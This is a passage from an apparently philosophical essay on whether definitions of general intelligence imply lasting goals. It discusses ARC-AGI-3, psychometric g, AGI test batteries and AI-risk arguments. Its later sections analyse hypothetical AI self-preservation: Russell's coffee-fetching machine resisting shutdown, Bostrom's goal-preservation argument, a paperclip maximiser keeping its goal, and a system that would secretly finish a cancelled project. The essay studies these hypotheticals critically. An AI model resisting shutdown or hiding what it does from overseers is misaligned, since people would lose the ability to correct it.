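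His test for adaptation also works with assigned goals. According to the book, we should ask whether the system would achieve its goal if the future were consistent with its past experience, rather than whether it actually does. Suppose a translator's client has always wanted British spelling and switches to American without telling anyone. The translator's next letter fails, but she had adapted well to what she knew. To judge this, an observer needs to know what she was trying to do, but not whether she cares about spelling once the letter has gone. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply to Wang, suggests that task success should play a slightly larger role in his definition. That change would give more weight to the scoring rule without requiring a more lasting goal.

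Wang's account of how to build general systems does include lasting goals. In his 2012 conference paper *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, he argues that such a system should always maintain a structure of several goals, which he describes as persistent, spontaneous, mutually restricting and changing over time. This is close to the claim, though the goals may change.

Wang's definition alone doesn't support his thesis about persistent goals. A system with too little time for everything it has to do must decide what to leave out, so it needs a way to compare goals from different contexts. But it could compare them by a rule that somebody else supplies. A translator with two urgent jobs, for example, can do whichever arrived first, or ask the office manager. Lack of time gives her a reason to have some standing rule, but she can have one without having a standing ambition. Wang's thesis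 therefore needs support from what is known about building such systems.

### Games without instructions

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 include examples of the rule that the test-taker has to find. The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games and gives the player much less information. *ARC-AGI-3* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It aims to test this ability in settings where the player must find out what to do.

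The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, but each game allows only some of these actions. Nobody explains what the keys do or what ends a level. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers avoided similarities to existing games. But they relied on some basic knowledge that people share, including how to recognise that certain objects on the screen act with intent.

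The score depends on the number of actions the player takes, including exploratory ones. For each completed level, the evaluators divide a human baseline by the player's number of actions and square the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and a model takes 100, it scores $(10/100)^2$, or 1%. Later levels count for more, and time spent thinking does not affect the score.

The paper lists four components of "agentic intelligence": exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. It describes goal-setting as identifying interesting or desirable future states without instructions, and says the agent must decide what to target from "its own intrinsic drive and environmental cues". Taken literally, this description puts part of the claim into the definition, because a system without a drive of its own would lack one of the components no matter how many games it won.

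The scoring doesn't require players to set their own goals. Each game has a win condition that its designers fixed in advance. A player who decided to turn the whole screen blue instead would be setting her own goal, but she would score nothing. The prompt for the models even opens by assigning a goal: "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The model has to discover what winning consists of.

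Elsewhere the paper uses the more accurate phrase "goal inference", while *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's competition, announced that the new test would require "goal acquisition". Inferring a goal, acquiring one and setting one are different achievements. A detective can infer what a burglar wanted without wanting it, and a new employee can adopt the firm's targets without having any say in them. ARC-AGI-3 directly tests goal inference. It tests goal acquisition only to the extent that a player has to act on the goal it has inferred, and it hardly tests goal setting.

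At release, no leading model could do much of this. The best score reported in the paper's April revision was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For the official scores, the foundation gives every model the same prompt and no harness (extra software that helps a model play). Researchers at Duke University, for example, built a harness that lets a model run code to search its record of earlier moves.

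The differences between scores with and without a harness are much easier to explain by what the model could keep track of, and by how well the researchers' strategy suited the game, than by intrinsic drive. On one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On another, it scored 0.0% both ways. If the scores measured intrinsic drive, a harness could supply a great deal of it.

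### Inferring a goal and keeping it

Suppose a player discovers that moving a yellow block into a corner completes each level of a game. She has worked out what that game rewards. If she kept pushing yellow blocks into corners in the next game, even after seeing that this achieved nothing, she would be carrying the goal over from the first. The benchmark rewards her for discovering the goal but penalises her for carrying it over, because wasted moves lower the score.

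The designers also made it unlikely that one game's goal would be useful in another. As a practical check, they asked whether a single program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. A way of finding things out, such as pressing each key once and watching what moves, should still help from game to game.

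A defender could say that players must carry something from level to level, because later levels build on ideas from earlier ones. If each level is a context, a good player keeps the goal of the game across several contexts. I think we should grant this, but the persistence is modest. The translator likewise keeps one client's wishes in mind through all ten chapters of a book and drops them when the book is finished.

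In the human tests, there was a goal that spanned the games. Participants received a fixed fee of $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. A few of them rushed, often abandoning harder games to try more easy ones. The foundation excluded their sessions, attributing the behaviour to a misunderstanding of the incentives. If these participants were trying to collect as many $5 payments as possible, they were giving up success in one game for success in others, as a cross-context goal can lead someone to do. This made them worse subjects for a test of how efficiently people learn each game.

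### Does efficient learning need curiosity?

The best objection to this is that a system that learns efficiently in any environment must be disposed to seek out what it doesn't know. This disposition leads to different actions in different places, as the translator's political ambition did. So perhaps skill acquisition brings back a cross-context goal after all, the goal of finding things out.

Learning does not always require a system to choose what to look at. In ARC-AGI-1, the system is given the examples and can infer the rule from them. Chollet's definition covers both these tasks and interactive ones.

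Even when exploration is necessary, the goal of the present task can be enough to explain it. Suppose a player has ten moves and two buttons. The left button scores a point half the time. The right button has a 40% chance of being sound, in which case it always scores, and otherwise it never does. Pressing only the left button brings 5 points on average. Trying the right button first, and going back to the left one if it fails, brings

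$$0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times (9 \times 0.5) = 6.7$$

A player who cares only about points in this game will therefore try the unknown button. If she has only one move left, she won't, because 0.4 is less than 0.5. Someone who always wants to know how buttons work might press it anyway.

ARC-AGI-3 would penalise this second kind of curiosity. If the human baseline for a level is 20 actions, an agent that could match it but spends 20 more finding out what else the game can do would score 25% on that level instead of 100%. Efficient learning requires enough exploration for the task, but exploring more than that makes the learner less efficient, unless what it finds helps with a later level.

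A designer can also make exploration a fixed step in a program. The agent in *Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) explores because its schedule starts with an exploring phase, followed by separate phases for verifying and planning. It solved 4 of the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, while a version without the exploring phase scored zero. This is weak evidence that exploration matters, because Liew also finds that unintelligent strategies, such as repeating one action, are enough for all 25.

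StochasticGoose, the winner of a preview competition in 2025, is closer to the kind of system the objection is about. It learned to predict which actions would change the picture on the screen and used these predictions to guide its search. It scored 12.58% on games that its makers hadn't seen. An observer might predict its moves in every game quite well by supposing that it likes to make things happen. By the standard of short descriptions, this would justify ascribing to it a preference that spans the games.

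So a defender can find a cross-context goal here, a liking for changes on the screen, but it gives a system no reason to prefer one political party to another, or to do anything once the game is over. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) includes motivation among the requirements for intelligence, yet allows that an "uncaring" algorithm that only does as it is told could count as intelligent.

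A stronger version of the objection concerns how efficient learners develop. Children spend hours taking things apart without being set a task, and this may be part of how they become good at learning. If the only feasible way to build a machine that learns as well as people do were to give it the same open-ended curiosity, efficient learners would in practice have a substantial goal of their own. That goal could also interfere with their work. A translator who is curious enough might read confidential files a client left on the desk, and take longer to translate the letter she was given.

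## Do definitions by tested competence remove the goals?

Competence-based definitions count a system as generally intelligent if it does well enough at a wide enough range of tasks or abilities. They measure skill, which Chollet warned is a poor guide to intelligence because training can produce it at almost any task. Aims play little part in these definitions, so anyone who accepts one and wants to argue from general intelligence to lasting goals needs a separate premise about goals.

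### General intelligence in psychology

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single factor, *g* or general intelligence, explained this. Krakauer points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) that in psychology the term therefore describes correlations between abilities, not simply how many abilities somebody has. If marks in French, algebra and chess were unrelated across the population, there would be no *g* to find, even if one student came top in all three.

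A common way to estimate *g* is to look for the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. If $K$ tests all correlate with one another to the same degree $r$, the share it captures is

$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

Four unrelated tests give 25%, and four tests that correlate at 0.9 give 92.5%. In human data, the figure is typically 40% to 60%.

Krakauer repeats the exercise with language models in place of people, using 39 models and 14 benchmarks. Among the eight benchmarks with enough data to compare, all 28 pairwise correlations are positive. On a set of four benchmarks, the general factor captures 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 on. The second figure is based on just four models. Later models also tend to beat earlier ones at everything, which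 by itself makes the scores correlate.

This calculation uses only a table of marks, so aims play no part in it. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical regularity, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that would explain it, such as processing speed. Some psychologists deny that any such capacity exists and think that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping processes. Motivation could also contribute to the correlations. If some candidates tried hard on every paper and others on none, marks on different papers would correlate even if the abilities they tested were unrelated, and part of *g* would reflect a general disposition to try hard on tests. Researchers would have to study the candidates to find this out, because the definition of *g* is the same whether or not effort contributes.

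### Ten abilities at 10% each

In Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of how human abilities fit together, *g* sits above a layer of broad abilities, each covering several narrow ones. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from one version of the theory. The list includes reasoning, memory, touch and smell, but no motives.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns this theory into a test for machines. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". It leaves out physical abilities and divides the rest into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score.

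| Domain | What a system has to do | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Know common sense, science, history and culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understand and produce text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solve new kinds of problem | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Hold and update information | 2% | 4% |
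| Long-term memory storage | Keep what it has recently learned | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recall fluently without inventing things | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpret and create images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Recognise and produce speech and rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Do simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

These scores date from October 2025, so the table leaves out models released since. The paper acknowledges that other weights would also be reasonable. Adding up the scores is also a choice, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead re-scores the battery with averages that penalise uneven scores. GPT-4 had full marks in four of the five parts of general knowledge and none in the fifth, culture. Its ordinary average there is 80%, but its geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them, is 6.3% when the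 zero is replaced by a tiny positive number.

The battery does mention goals in its definition of planning, which is devising a sequence of actions to achieve a specific goal and is worth 1% of the total. In the sample question, a traveller has 14 days and wants to spend seven in Reykjavik, four in London and five in Bucharest. She must meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14, and the only direct flights connect London with the other two cities. The answer is to start in Reykjavik, fly to London on day 7 and go on to Bucharest on day 10, counting each travel day for both cities. A model can work this out without sharing the traveller's goal.

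One item in the memory domain, "personalization adherence", comes closer to a lasting aim. It requires a system to link particular rules, preferences or corrections to an interaction and apply them "consistently and unprompted over time". A translator has this ability if a client tells her once that he hates semicolons and she leaves them out of all his later letters. But the preference that persists is the client's, and it gives her no reason to avoid semicolons in anyone else's letters.

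*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related difficulty that Hendrycks and colleagues don't state whether performing when prompted is enough to qualify as AGI, although the structure of the battery implies that autonomous agency is not part of the definition. If it is enough, a system that does nothing until prompted can be an AGI. Their examples suggest this reading, because most of them are questions or instructions. If a system instead had to start work unprompted, something would have to trigger it, but a schedule could do that as well as a goal of its own.

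### Performance, generality and autonomy

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind, places systems on a grid of performance and generality instead of setting a single pass mark. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel summarise the levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). A "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The Go program AlphaGo is a narrow Virtuoso system. General systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging", the lowest level above no AI.

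According to *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), "general" on this grid means covering a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid makes generality all or nothing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that they instead propose five grades, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. These grades measure breadth more finely but add nothing about aims.

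*Defining AI Agents* also reports Morris and colleagues' view that what matters is what a system can do, not how it does it. On that principle, the two robots that behaved identically until each job was over would get the same level, even though one then put up political posters.

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate scale, from AI used as a tool to AI that acts as a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but people still have to decide how much to allow. Similarly, an employer could check every page a brilliant translator writes or let her send her work straight to the printer.

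Even a fully autonomous system need not have a cross-context goal, because it could take its aims from someone else, like the machine adviser. Separating the scales therefore leaves open whether people will let capable systems act on their own, and whether systems that do will have aims beyond their assignments.

### Competence without one competent agent

These definitions grade one system at a time, but Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a world in which general competence need not belong to any single agent. Drexler argues that standard definitions of superintelligence conflate learning with competence. The two usually go together in people, but engineers can train a model and then use it without further learning. Ng's *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) uses the similar case of a language model with fixed parameters and no randomness to argue that a system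 can be intelligent within a domain even if it can no longer learn.

A frozen model starts each new job with only what it acquired in training and what people give it for that job. What it acquired in training might include a goal, so freezing doesn't rule out the claim. But freezing prevents a new goal from forming through experience accumulated from job to job.

Drexler's main proposal is that many services could together supply general capability, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources and time. One service might translate and another check points of law, while others develop new services as people need them. Similarly, a translation agency can accept a Finnish patent by hiring someone who reads Finnish, although nobody on its staff can translate everything.

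If such a collection of services counts as a generally capable system, it may be a counterexample to the claim, because no service in it needs an aim beyond its own task. A defender may answer that the claim was only about single agents. That restriction is legitimate, but the defender is then not claiming that competence alone implies lasting goals, and something about being a single agent has to supply them.

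The comparison also favours the defender in one way, because real agencies have lasting aims. Their owners want profit, which affects the jobs they accept and how hard they press clients to come back. A collection of AI services would have owners too, and perhaps a service that coordinated the others. Engineers and economists would have to work out whether that coordinator would need a goal of its own, and whether a single agent would be cheaper or faster than the collection.

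### Prediction, imitation and understanding

Some definitions leave out action as well as goals. In *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), David Gamez proposes measuring a system's intelligence by how accurately it can predict, partly because earlier universal measures depend on goals and rewards, which he thinks causes serious problems.

In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares six kinds of definition. He finds that those based on prediction explain a lot and are practical to test, but don't adequately connect predictions with behaviour and benefit. He therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately and to benefit from the predictions. This raises the question of who must benefit. A forecaster may predict rain perfectly while only the farmers who read her forecasts benefit. If the predictor has to benefit, then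 it must have interests, which brings Chen's definition closer to Sternberg's. But something can have interests without having goals, since a plant benefits from rain without pursuing anything.

Ng starts from a different problem, which is that Legg and Hutter's definition is hard to apply where there is no clear goal or reward, as when a program generates pictures. Ng instead defines intelligence as the ability to generate new examples of a concept from existing ones. Judges score the original and new examples, and the system's error is the largest gap any judge finds between the two sets. Suppose three judges rate some formal letters 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for formality, and a machine's imitations 0.9, 0.75 and 0.5. The largest gap is 0.2, so the machine meets the definition for formal letters at any tolerance of 0.2 or more.

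The judges' ratings are a scoring rule, and behaviour that achieves goals is only one of many concepts a system might exemplify. The definition's drawback is its breadth. Ng accepts that a species expresses intelligence by producing new generations, and that a company does so by making products under one brand.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, leaves even correctness out of the basic measure:

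$$\mathcal{I}(S) = \frac{\log N(S)}{C(S)}$$

Here $N(S)$ is the number of independent outputs that system $S$ can produce (outputs that don't help predict one another), and $C(S)$ is the length of a full description of the system. A 100-by-100 multiplication table has 10,000 entries and takes up about 70,000 bits. The multiplication method taught in school takes about 800 bits and gives the same answers, so it scores nearly 90 times as high. It also works for longer numbers, which the table doesn't cover. For Choi, a system knows a domain when the number of cases it covers can grow without limit while its description stays the same length.

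Choi answers the objection that intelligence requires goals by saying that the measure captures the computational capacity that makes achieving goals possible, so nobody has to specify the goals. This is a fair reply, but Choi's account of how such a system works still includes a goal. The system applies one rule repeatedly, and part of the rule checks whether "the goal has been reached". For instance, someone who multiplies 3 by 4 through repeated addition keeps count and stops after the fourth 3. This goal comes with the problem, and reaching it ends the work, whereas a cross-context goal would persist into the next problem.

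Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the ten-domain battery, has proposed making AI safer by separating understanding from acting. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with several colleagues, describes a "Scientist AI" in which one part forms theories to explain what it observes and another uses them to answer questions while keeping track of uncertainty. It is unclear whether such a system could understand as much as one that acts, because scientists learn a good deal by choosing what to try. But the proposal makes sense only if a system can understand the world without wanting to change it, and nothing in the meaning of "understanding" or "wanting" rules that out.

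### Projects that last for months

Most sample items in the ten-domain battery take minutes, but some memory tests span days or weeks. An evaluator who wanted tasks more like those in a job could add long projects, such as translating a 900-page history in six months.

To pass, a system would need good French, but it would also have to remember in May how it had translated a military rank in January, keep backups, chase the publisher for a missing chapter and resist distractions. By the standard of short descriptions, "it is trying to finish the history" would predict very well what it did from day to day. One could say that a definition based on this battery requires cross-context goals after all, because its tasks require them.

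This is partly right if every chapter and every phone call counts as a separate context, as with the levels of a game. But the publisher gives the translator this goal and can withdraw it, and the goal gives her no reason to alter the birth certificate she translates for someone else the same afternoon. Her political ambition did not come from the publisher, who cannot withdraw it, and it does give her a reason to alter the certificate.

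The difference between a system carrying out an instruction and one with a lasting goal of its own shrinks as projects get longer and broader. If a system were told to keep a party in power for fifty years, the person who gave the instruction might not be around to withdraw it. While the project lasted, the system would have many of the same reasons to stay in operation and gather resources as one with a lasting goal of its own.

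Success at such a project would still tell us little about what the system would do afterwards. It might not even show whether the system would stop if asked. If evaluators never cancel a project halfway, a translator who would stop at the publisher's request gets the same marks as one who would secretly finish the book.

### Is motivation necessary?

Ma and Narayanan argue more directly that motivation is part of intelligence. They define intelligence by four properties: motivation, predictive ability, an understanding of causality, and learning from experience. They support this definition by arguing that an agent with all four would satisfy each of five established definitions, including Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's.

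If $M$, $P$, $C$ and $L$ stand for having these properties, and $D$ for satisfying one of the definitions, the argument is for

$$M \wedge P \wedge C \wedge L \rightarrow D$$

Showing that motivation is necessary requires $D \rightarrow M$, which doesn't follow. A car, a full tank, a licence and a map may be enough to get someone to Paris, but they aren't necessary, because people can also go by train.

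Their main conclusion is that intelligence requires grounding, which ties symbols to things outside them. They argue that every property except prediction needs grounding, and that prediction alone satisfies none of the five definitions. Even if this argument is sound, it doesn't follow that intelligence requires motivation. An agent that understood causes but had no motivation would also be grounded, and the argument doesn't rule out that it could be intelligent.

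They also make the stronger claim that learning from experience, as Chollet's definition requires, needs an understanding of utility, which they treat as motivation. A learner needs something to distinguish better responses from worse ones, but in Chollet's setup the scoring function can provide it. A more promising case is the psychologist David Wechsler's definition, which includes the capacity "to act purposefully". Acting purposefully requires a purpose, but someone can have the *capacity* to do so without having a purpose at the moment, as the translator does between commissions.

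In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) says that a property is necessary for general intelligence only if a system without it would fail to meet the definition across some non-trivial class of domains. To test whether cross-context goals are necessary, then, we should look for tasks that a system couldn't master without an aim that outlasts those tasks.

Long projects don't qualify, because an assigned goal can last as long as the project does. Problems that nobody has thought to assign are better candidates. A translator who cares about honest dealing in general might notice that a contract breaks a law her client never asked about. But she would also mention it if she had been told to report anything that looks illegal. A defender would have to show that there are important problems no such instruction could cover.

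Ma and Narayanan's notion of motivation requires much less than a cross-context goal. For them, an agent must know its current state and a desired one, and rank perceptions as good or bad with regard to "a given goal". In their thought experiment, a language model on the internet takes its goals from a cooperative human, who might ask it to make a certain amount of money by a deadline. They regard the ability to create new goals autonomously as a human property that intelligence doesn't require. They treat even survival, which some theories consider the basis of intelligence, as one difficult, long-running goal that a sufficiently complex digital goal could replace. At most, their argument shows that an intelligent agent needs some goal while it is working.

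### What a battery can miss

Competence-based definitions avoid begging the question, but performance on a list of tests may be a poor guide to what a machine will get done in the world. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't directly predict automation or economic effects. They also warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia.

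Dhar and colleagues found a similar gap with tests of a single ability. Language models that did better on Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles didn't necessarily do better on LMArena, which ranks models by human preference, or on practical tasks such as extracting information from text. Dhar and colleagues also point out that two systems can have the same average over many tasks when one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest.

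Tests may also leave out qualities such as initiative and persistence. A translator can pass every examination and still miss deadlines, give up on difficult books and never ask clients what they meant. Testing for these qualities would better predict her career, but it would also come closer to requiring sustained pursuit of goals. Short tests are best at avoiding that requirement, but they provide the least evidence of what a machine would do if left to work on its own for a year.

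A defender might therefore restrict the claim to systems that remain effective for long periods without supervision. Hendrycks and colleagues define an extreme case, "Self-Sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. It would be hard to predict the behavior of a system that did these things without ascribing a lasting goal to it. But they define Self-Sustaining AI separately from AGI and allow that it could arrive earlier or later. Anyone who expects the two to arrive together has to explain why a machine that matched an educated adult in all ten domains would also sustain itself.

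## Do arguments for AI risk depend on the goal-relative definition?

Writers who warn about advanced AI often define intelligence by success at achieving goals, and they often describe future machines that pursue a single goal relentlessly. The most influential of them use the definition to argue about which goals a capable machine could have, or how thoroughly it would pursue them. They assume separately that the machine has a goal. If they inferred the relentless pursuit of a goal from the definition, they would be making the numbered argument from the first section.

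### What the definition does in each argument

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defines intelligence roughly as "the capacity for instrumental reasoning", or skill at finding means to a given end. His orthogonality thesis, that intelligence and final goals (those an agent pursues for their own sake) can vary independently, depends on this definition. Since a search for good plans can serve any goal, we can't infer an agent's goals from how well it plans. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) explains that if intelligence is means-end reasoning, intelligent agents are not guaranteed to be benevolent. If intelligence included wisdom, the thesis would need a different defence.

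The definition also lets Bostrom avoid a dispute about rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and so would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit argues that this is irrational. Bostrom needn't disagree, because the man could still count as highly intelligent under the definition if he were very good at arranging for all his suffering to fall on Tuesdays.

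Bostrom pictures intelligence and motivation as the two axes of a graph on which each point is a possible agent. Plotting an agent on this graph assumes that it has a goal, since it needs a position on the motivation axis. The graph therefore doesn't show that every intelligent system has a goal, just as a chart of dogs' weights against their owners' incomes doesn't show that every dog has an owner.

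Read literally, the orthogonality thesis counts against the claim that a highly intelligent agent must have goals that last from one context to the next. If high intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, it can presumably be combined with the goal of translating one page and then stopping. A defender of the claim could reply that only lasting aims count as final goals, but that would make the thesis narrower than Bostrom's wording. The thesis doesn't count against the weaker view that most capable systems will in fact have lasting goals, because Bostrom says in a footnote that it concerns what is logically possible.

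His paper introduces lasting goals when it discusses the convergent instrumental goals that Taylor later built into her definition. He begins his argument about self-preservation by supposing that an agent has a final goal that "extends some way into the future". Such an agent can do more for its goal if it survives and keeps the goal, so it has a reason to protect both itself and the goal. This supports the claim that a long-term goal will tend to persist, but it assumes that the agent already has one. If the translator's sole goal is to deliver a contract by Friday, the argument shows only that she has a reason to stay alive until Friday.

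The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses a more loaded word, "wants". In *Human Compatible*, quoted in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021), he judges how intelligent a thing is by whether "what it does is likely to achieve what it wants", given what it has perceived. Like Sternberg's definition, this one seems to require that anything intelligent wants something. But Russell's best-known example needs only an assigned goal. A machine sent to fetch coffee has a reason, until the coffee arrives, to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's off.

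Russell describes the standard way of building AI as feeding objectives into optimising machines. His "King Midas problem" is that people may get exactly what they asked for, with terrible results. The definition supports one step of this argument, that a more intelligent machine will pursue a badly chosen objective more effectively. That could be disastrous within a single task. Because the objective comes from the way engineers build the machine, removing the word "wants" from the definition would not weaken the argument.

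Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defines an artificial intelligence as an algorithm that shows "an ability to achieve goals in varied and general situations". In a footnote, he presents its having goals as an assumption, not a result: "We need to assume it has goals, of course." By his informal test, an agent has a goal if it reaches much the same result wherever it starts, so an agent that always ends up making ice cream has ice cream among its goals. The translator's goals are harder to identify by this test because she produces a contract on Monday and a poem on Tuesday, but that doesn't make her less able.

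Armstrong uses his definition to argue that highly intelligent agents with almost any final goal *can exist*. Anyone who denies this must hold the very implausible view that, for some goal, even a strongly motivated society with a million years and huge resources would fail to design an efficient system that pursued it. He also notes that the thesis would be trivially true of machines with a separate component for the goal, since engineers could swap one goal for another. He therefore concentrates on harder cases, such as neural networks and people, which have no such component.

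One of Armstrong's own examples separates ability from goals. He imagines a supercomputer outside the universe that predicts everything and advises an obedient agent inside it. The supercomputer does all the planning for the agent's goal and doesn't need to have goals of its own. Armstrong counts the pair as an "ultimate agent".

### Does the argument use two kinds of intelligence?

Müller and Cannon think that the standard argument for AI risk does equivocate, though on "intelligence" and not on "goals". They reconstruct it like this:

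1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity, such as a risk of extinction.

They think that each premise is true when read charitably, but that the charitable readings use different senses of "intelligence". The premise about control depends on general intelligence, for which they cite a competence-based definition from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. The premise about goals, the orthogonality thesis, depends on instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at serving a given goal without reflecting on it.

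Suppose "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument for AI risk. People sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act on the new ones. Someone brought up to spend her life counting grains of sand could come to see that as a waste. Müller and Cannon ask what would prevent a machine that surpasses people in every domain from doing the same, and conclude that the orthogonality thesis would need substantial new arguments.

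The argument could instead use instrumental intelligence throughout. Programs already play Go and chess better than any human, and they aren't a threat to humanity, because their calculations cover only the board. To become dangerous, a chess program would have to realise that the electricity supply and the opponent's health also affect its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They argue that a machine able to widen its view as the general does should also be able to ask whether its goal is worth pursuing. It seems arbitrary to them that a vastly improved Go program could reach the thought "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go".

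This dispute is about whether a machine would keep a goal it already has. The charge of equivocation could therefore succeed without showing that anyone had tacitly included lasting goals in a definition. If Müller and Cannon are right, general intelligence makes goals easier to change, which is a problem for the view that it brings a permanent goal.

They also consider two ways to rescue the argument. One is relativism, on which no goal is better than any other, so reflection has nothing to discover. The other is that a machine might see what is right but have no motivation to do it. They reply that people who warn about AI haven't defended relativism, and that a machine without moral motivation might lack motivation altogether, in which case it's unclear why it would be an existential risk.

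The second reply is too quick. In the online discussion *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, one reader pointed out that the orthogonality thesis concerns combinations of intelligence and goals, not of intelligence and beliefs about ethics. A machine that wants paperclips could work out that making them is wrong and still make them, because it would have plenty of motivation but no moral motivation. Another reader said that most people who worry about AI think only that a superintelligent system *could* escape human control. The paper's authors granted that this might change the form of the argument.

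A third reader offered AIXI-tl as a counterexample. This computable relative of AIXI, still far too slow to run, would do extremely well across environments and never revise its goal. The response was that AIXI can't reason about its goals at all, so it isn't an example of a system that does so and keeps them. But if reflecting on ethics is one more task, AIXI-tl could do it whenever an environment rewarded it, and could write a good essay arguing that paperclips are worthless without changing what it pursues. If it still doesn't count as generally intelligent because it never questions its own goal, then general intelligence has been defined to include openness to new goals, and Müller and Cannon's conflict between general intelligence and orthogonality is true by definition.

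### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, since otherwise people could do something it couldn't, but he denies that reflection would usually change its goals.

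Suppose a machine whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips considers switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is how many paperclips each would lead to, so it would nearly always keep its present goal. It would switch if, for example, a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did, and promised to maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ of them if it did. Even then, it would reason entirely from its original goal.

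Häggström answers the complaint about the Go program's thoughts by distinguishing the ability to consider a proposition from the ability to conclude that it's true. An intelligent machine can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence makes it less likely to conclude that it is. Likewise, a machine that cares only about Go can consider whether killing all humans has negative utility. If "utility" means games won, and killing all humans doesn't change that number, the proposition is false, so an intelligent machine rejects it.

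This seems a good answer to the charge of equivocation. A machine can have every human intellectual ability, including the ability to reason about ethics, and still judge everything by one fixed standard. But the answer works only if the machine has a final goal from the start and judges everything by that goal alone. Häggström assumes both when he asks the reader to imagine being a machine with the goal of maximising paperclips.

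The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip-maximising machine couldn't adopt a worthier goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips, only that of making them until it found something better. This is uncomfortably like Butch's treatment of people who don't laugh at his jokes, because his answer implies that any machine that seems to outgrow its final goal had a different one all along.

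Häggström admits that his answer has "a bit of circularity", because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of the theory he is defending. He is thinking mainly of moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. The paperclip machine might well abandon its goal of making paperclips if such truths exist, if any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and if it would then have to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold but doesn't rule it out.

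Even if all of this is right, his argument doesn't support the claim. He grants that it's debatable whether people have final goals, and suggests that our flexibility about goals is a symptom of confusion. A trained machine might be confused in the same way. His mechanism also doesn't make a short-lived goal last. Halfway through translating a contract, the translator would judge a proposal to abandon the job by whether the contract would still get translated. Once she has delivered the translation, that standard no longer gives her a reason to do anything.

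### Building good sense into the definition

Critics of these arguments can also rely on a definition of intelligence to reach the opposite conclusion. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* describes a debate on whether the quest for true AI is an existential risk. By this account, Mitchell, an AI researcher, contended that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people really mean by incomplete instructions. A machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to complete a simple task would lack common sense that even people have, she argued, so it would be a mistake to call its intelligence superhuman.

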